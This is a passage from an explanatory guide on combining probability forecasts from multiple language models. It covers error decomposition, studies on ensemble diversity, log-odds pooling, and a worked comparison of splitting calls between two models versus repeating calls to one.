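$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (p_b - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (p_b - \bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average error of the individual forecasts, and the second is their spread. If two models give the bridge an 80% and a 40% chance of opening on time, and it opens late, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Their combined forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.36, which is that average minus the spread of 0.04. When forecasts differ, the combined forecast's error is always lower than their average error, but not necessarily lower than the best forecast's. Repeated calls to one model usually give forecasts with little spread, so averaging them reduces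 the error only slightly.

#### Other models

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested every permitted way of dividing five samples per question among five available models on 113 forecasting questions. The best split took two samples from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to forecast, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

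Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, although it was the third most accurate on its own. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

The researchers drew only three samples per model, so the study doesn't directly show that five samples from one model would do worse. They also chose the best split of samples among models using the same questions they scored it on, and reported no confidence intervals. The exact split is probably less reliable than the general finding that adding a model with different errors can help more than adding a slightly better model whose errors resemble those of the models already included.

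In a larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (September 2026), Peng, Luo and colleagues tested whether two weaker forecasters can match a stronger one. They sorted forecasts from 70 model configurations into 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common, and learned how to weight each pair on separate training data. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster. In all 16, the best weaker pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score.

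Each group had about 70 weaker pairs on average, and finding a winner among 70 pairs is much easier than picking it in advance. Still, the result is useful for someone who can't use the strongest model because of its price or because the data must stay on their own computers. Adding more models to a pair didn't consistently help.

#### Different evidence and methods

Different models can still share an error if they all read the same outdated construction schedule. To avoid this, the user could give one call the engineers' documents and another the records of how late similar bridges opened. Splitting the evidence would leave each estimate with less information, so it makes most sense when one source might otherwise dominate the judgement.

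A plain average is often too cautious when the forecasts rest on different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and separate, independent pieces of evidence take each of them to 70%. Together the evidence supports about 84% (the same sum as for the saved note about the bridge, but here without double counting), while the average of the forecasts is still 70%. One of the methods that Peng and colleagues tested can allow for this. It adds the log-odds of the forecasts with learned weights $w_m$ and converts the sum back to a probability:

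$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_m w_m \ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}$$

If the weights add up to more than 1, the combined forecast can be more extreme than any individual forecast. If all the forecasts are based on the same documents, such weights would count the same evidence twice.

The user can also vary the method. One call might work through the remaining construction tasks, while another starts from the share of comparable projects that finished on time. Herzog and Hertwig's theory predicts a benefit from any second estimate that draws on partly different but still plausible knowledge. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* similarly proposes that, for people, combining intuitive and analytical estimates should help more than combining estimates of one kind. The same mistaken assumptions may affect a language model's estimates under both methods, so the user should check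 whether the errors differ on resolved questions.

### Ten calls to one model, or five to each of two?

Suppose a user can make ten calls per question and has two equally accurate models. A single answer from either is typically off by 20 points. The errors in two answers have a correlation of 0.9 if the answers come from the same model and 0.6 if they come from different models, close to the values that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured.

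To find the variance of the average, the user adds up the correlations over all 100 ordered pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself, and divides by 100. With ten calls to one model, there are 10 self-pairs and 90 pairs with a correlation of 0.9:

$$\frac{10 + 90 \times 0.9}{100}\,\sigma^2 = 0.91\,\sigma^2$$

With five calls to each model, 40 pairs come from the same model and 50 from different ones:

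$$\frac{10 + 40 \times 0.9 + 50 \times 0.6}{100}\,\sigma^2 = 0.76\,\sigma^2$$

| Plan | Effective sample size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One call to one model | 1.00 | 20.0 points |
| Ten calls to one model | 1.10 | 19.1 points |
| Unlimited calls to one model | 1.11 | 19.0 points |
| One call to each of two models | 1.25 | 17.9 points |
| Five calls to each of two models | 1.32 | 17.4 points |

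The user should split the calls between the models, because even one call to each gives a smaller typical error than any number of calls to a single model. With ten equally accurate models and the same correlation of 0.6, one call to each would reduce the typical error to 16.0 points.

The advantage depends on how different the two models are. With Spiro's correlation of 0.77 between models, five calls to each would leave a typical error of 18.4 points, only 0.7 less than ten calls to one model. The second model also has to be nearly as accurate as the first. At a correlation of 0.6, an equal split stops helping once the second model's typical error is about 19% larger than the first's, and at 0.77 the limit is about 7%. Accuracy and correlation can vary between kinds of question, so the user should estimate them from resolved questions similar to the new one.

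Calling each model five times instead of once reduces the error by only half a point, but it also shows how much each model's answers vary. If one model's answers cluster tightly around 70% and the other's around 45%, the models really disagree, and the user should find out why before averaging their answers.
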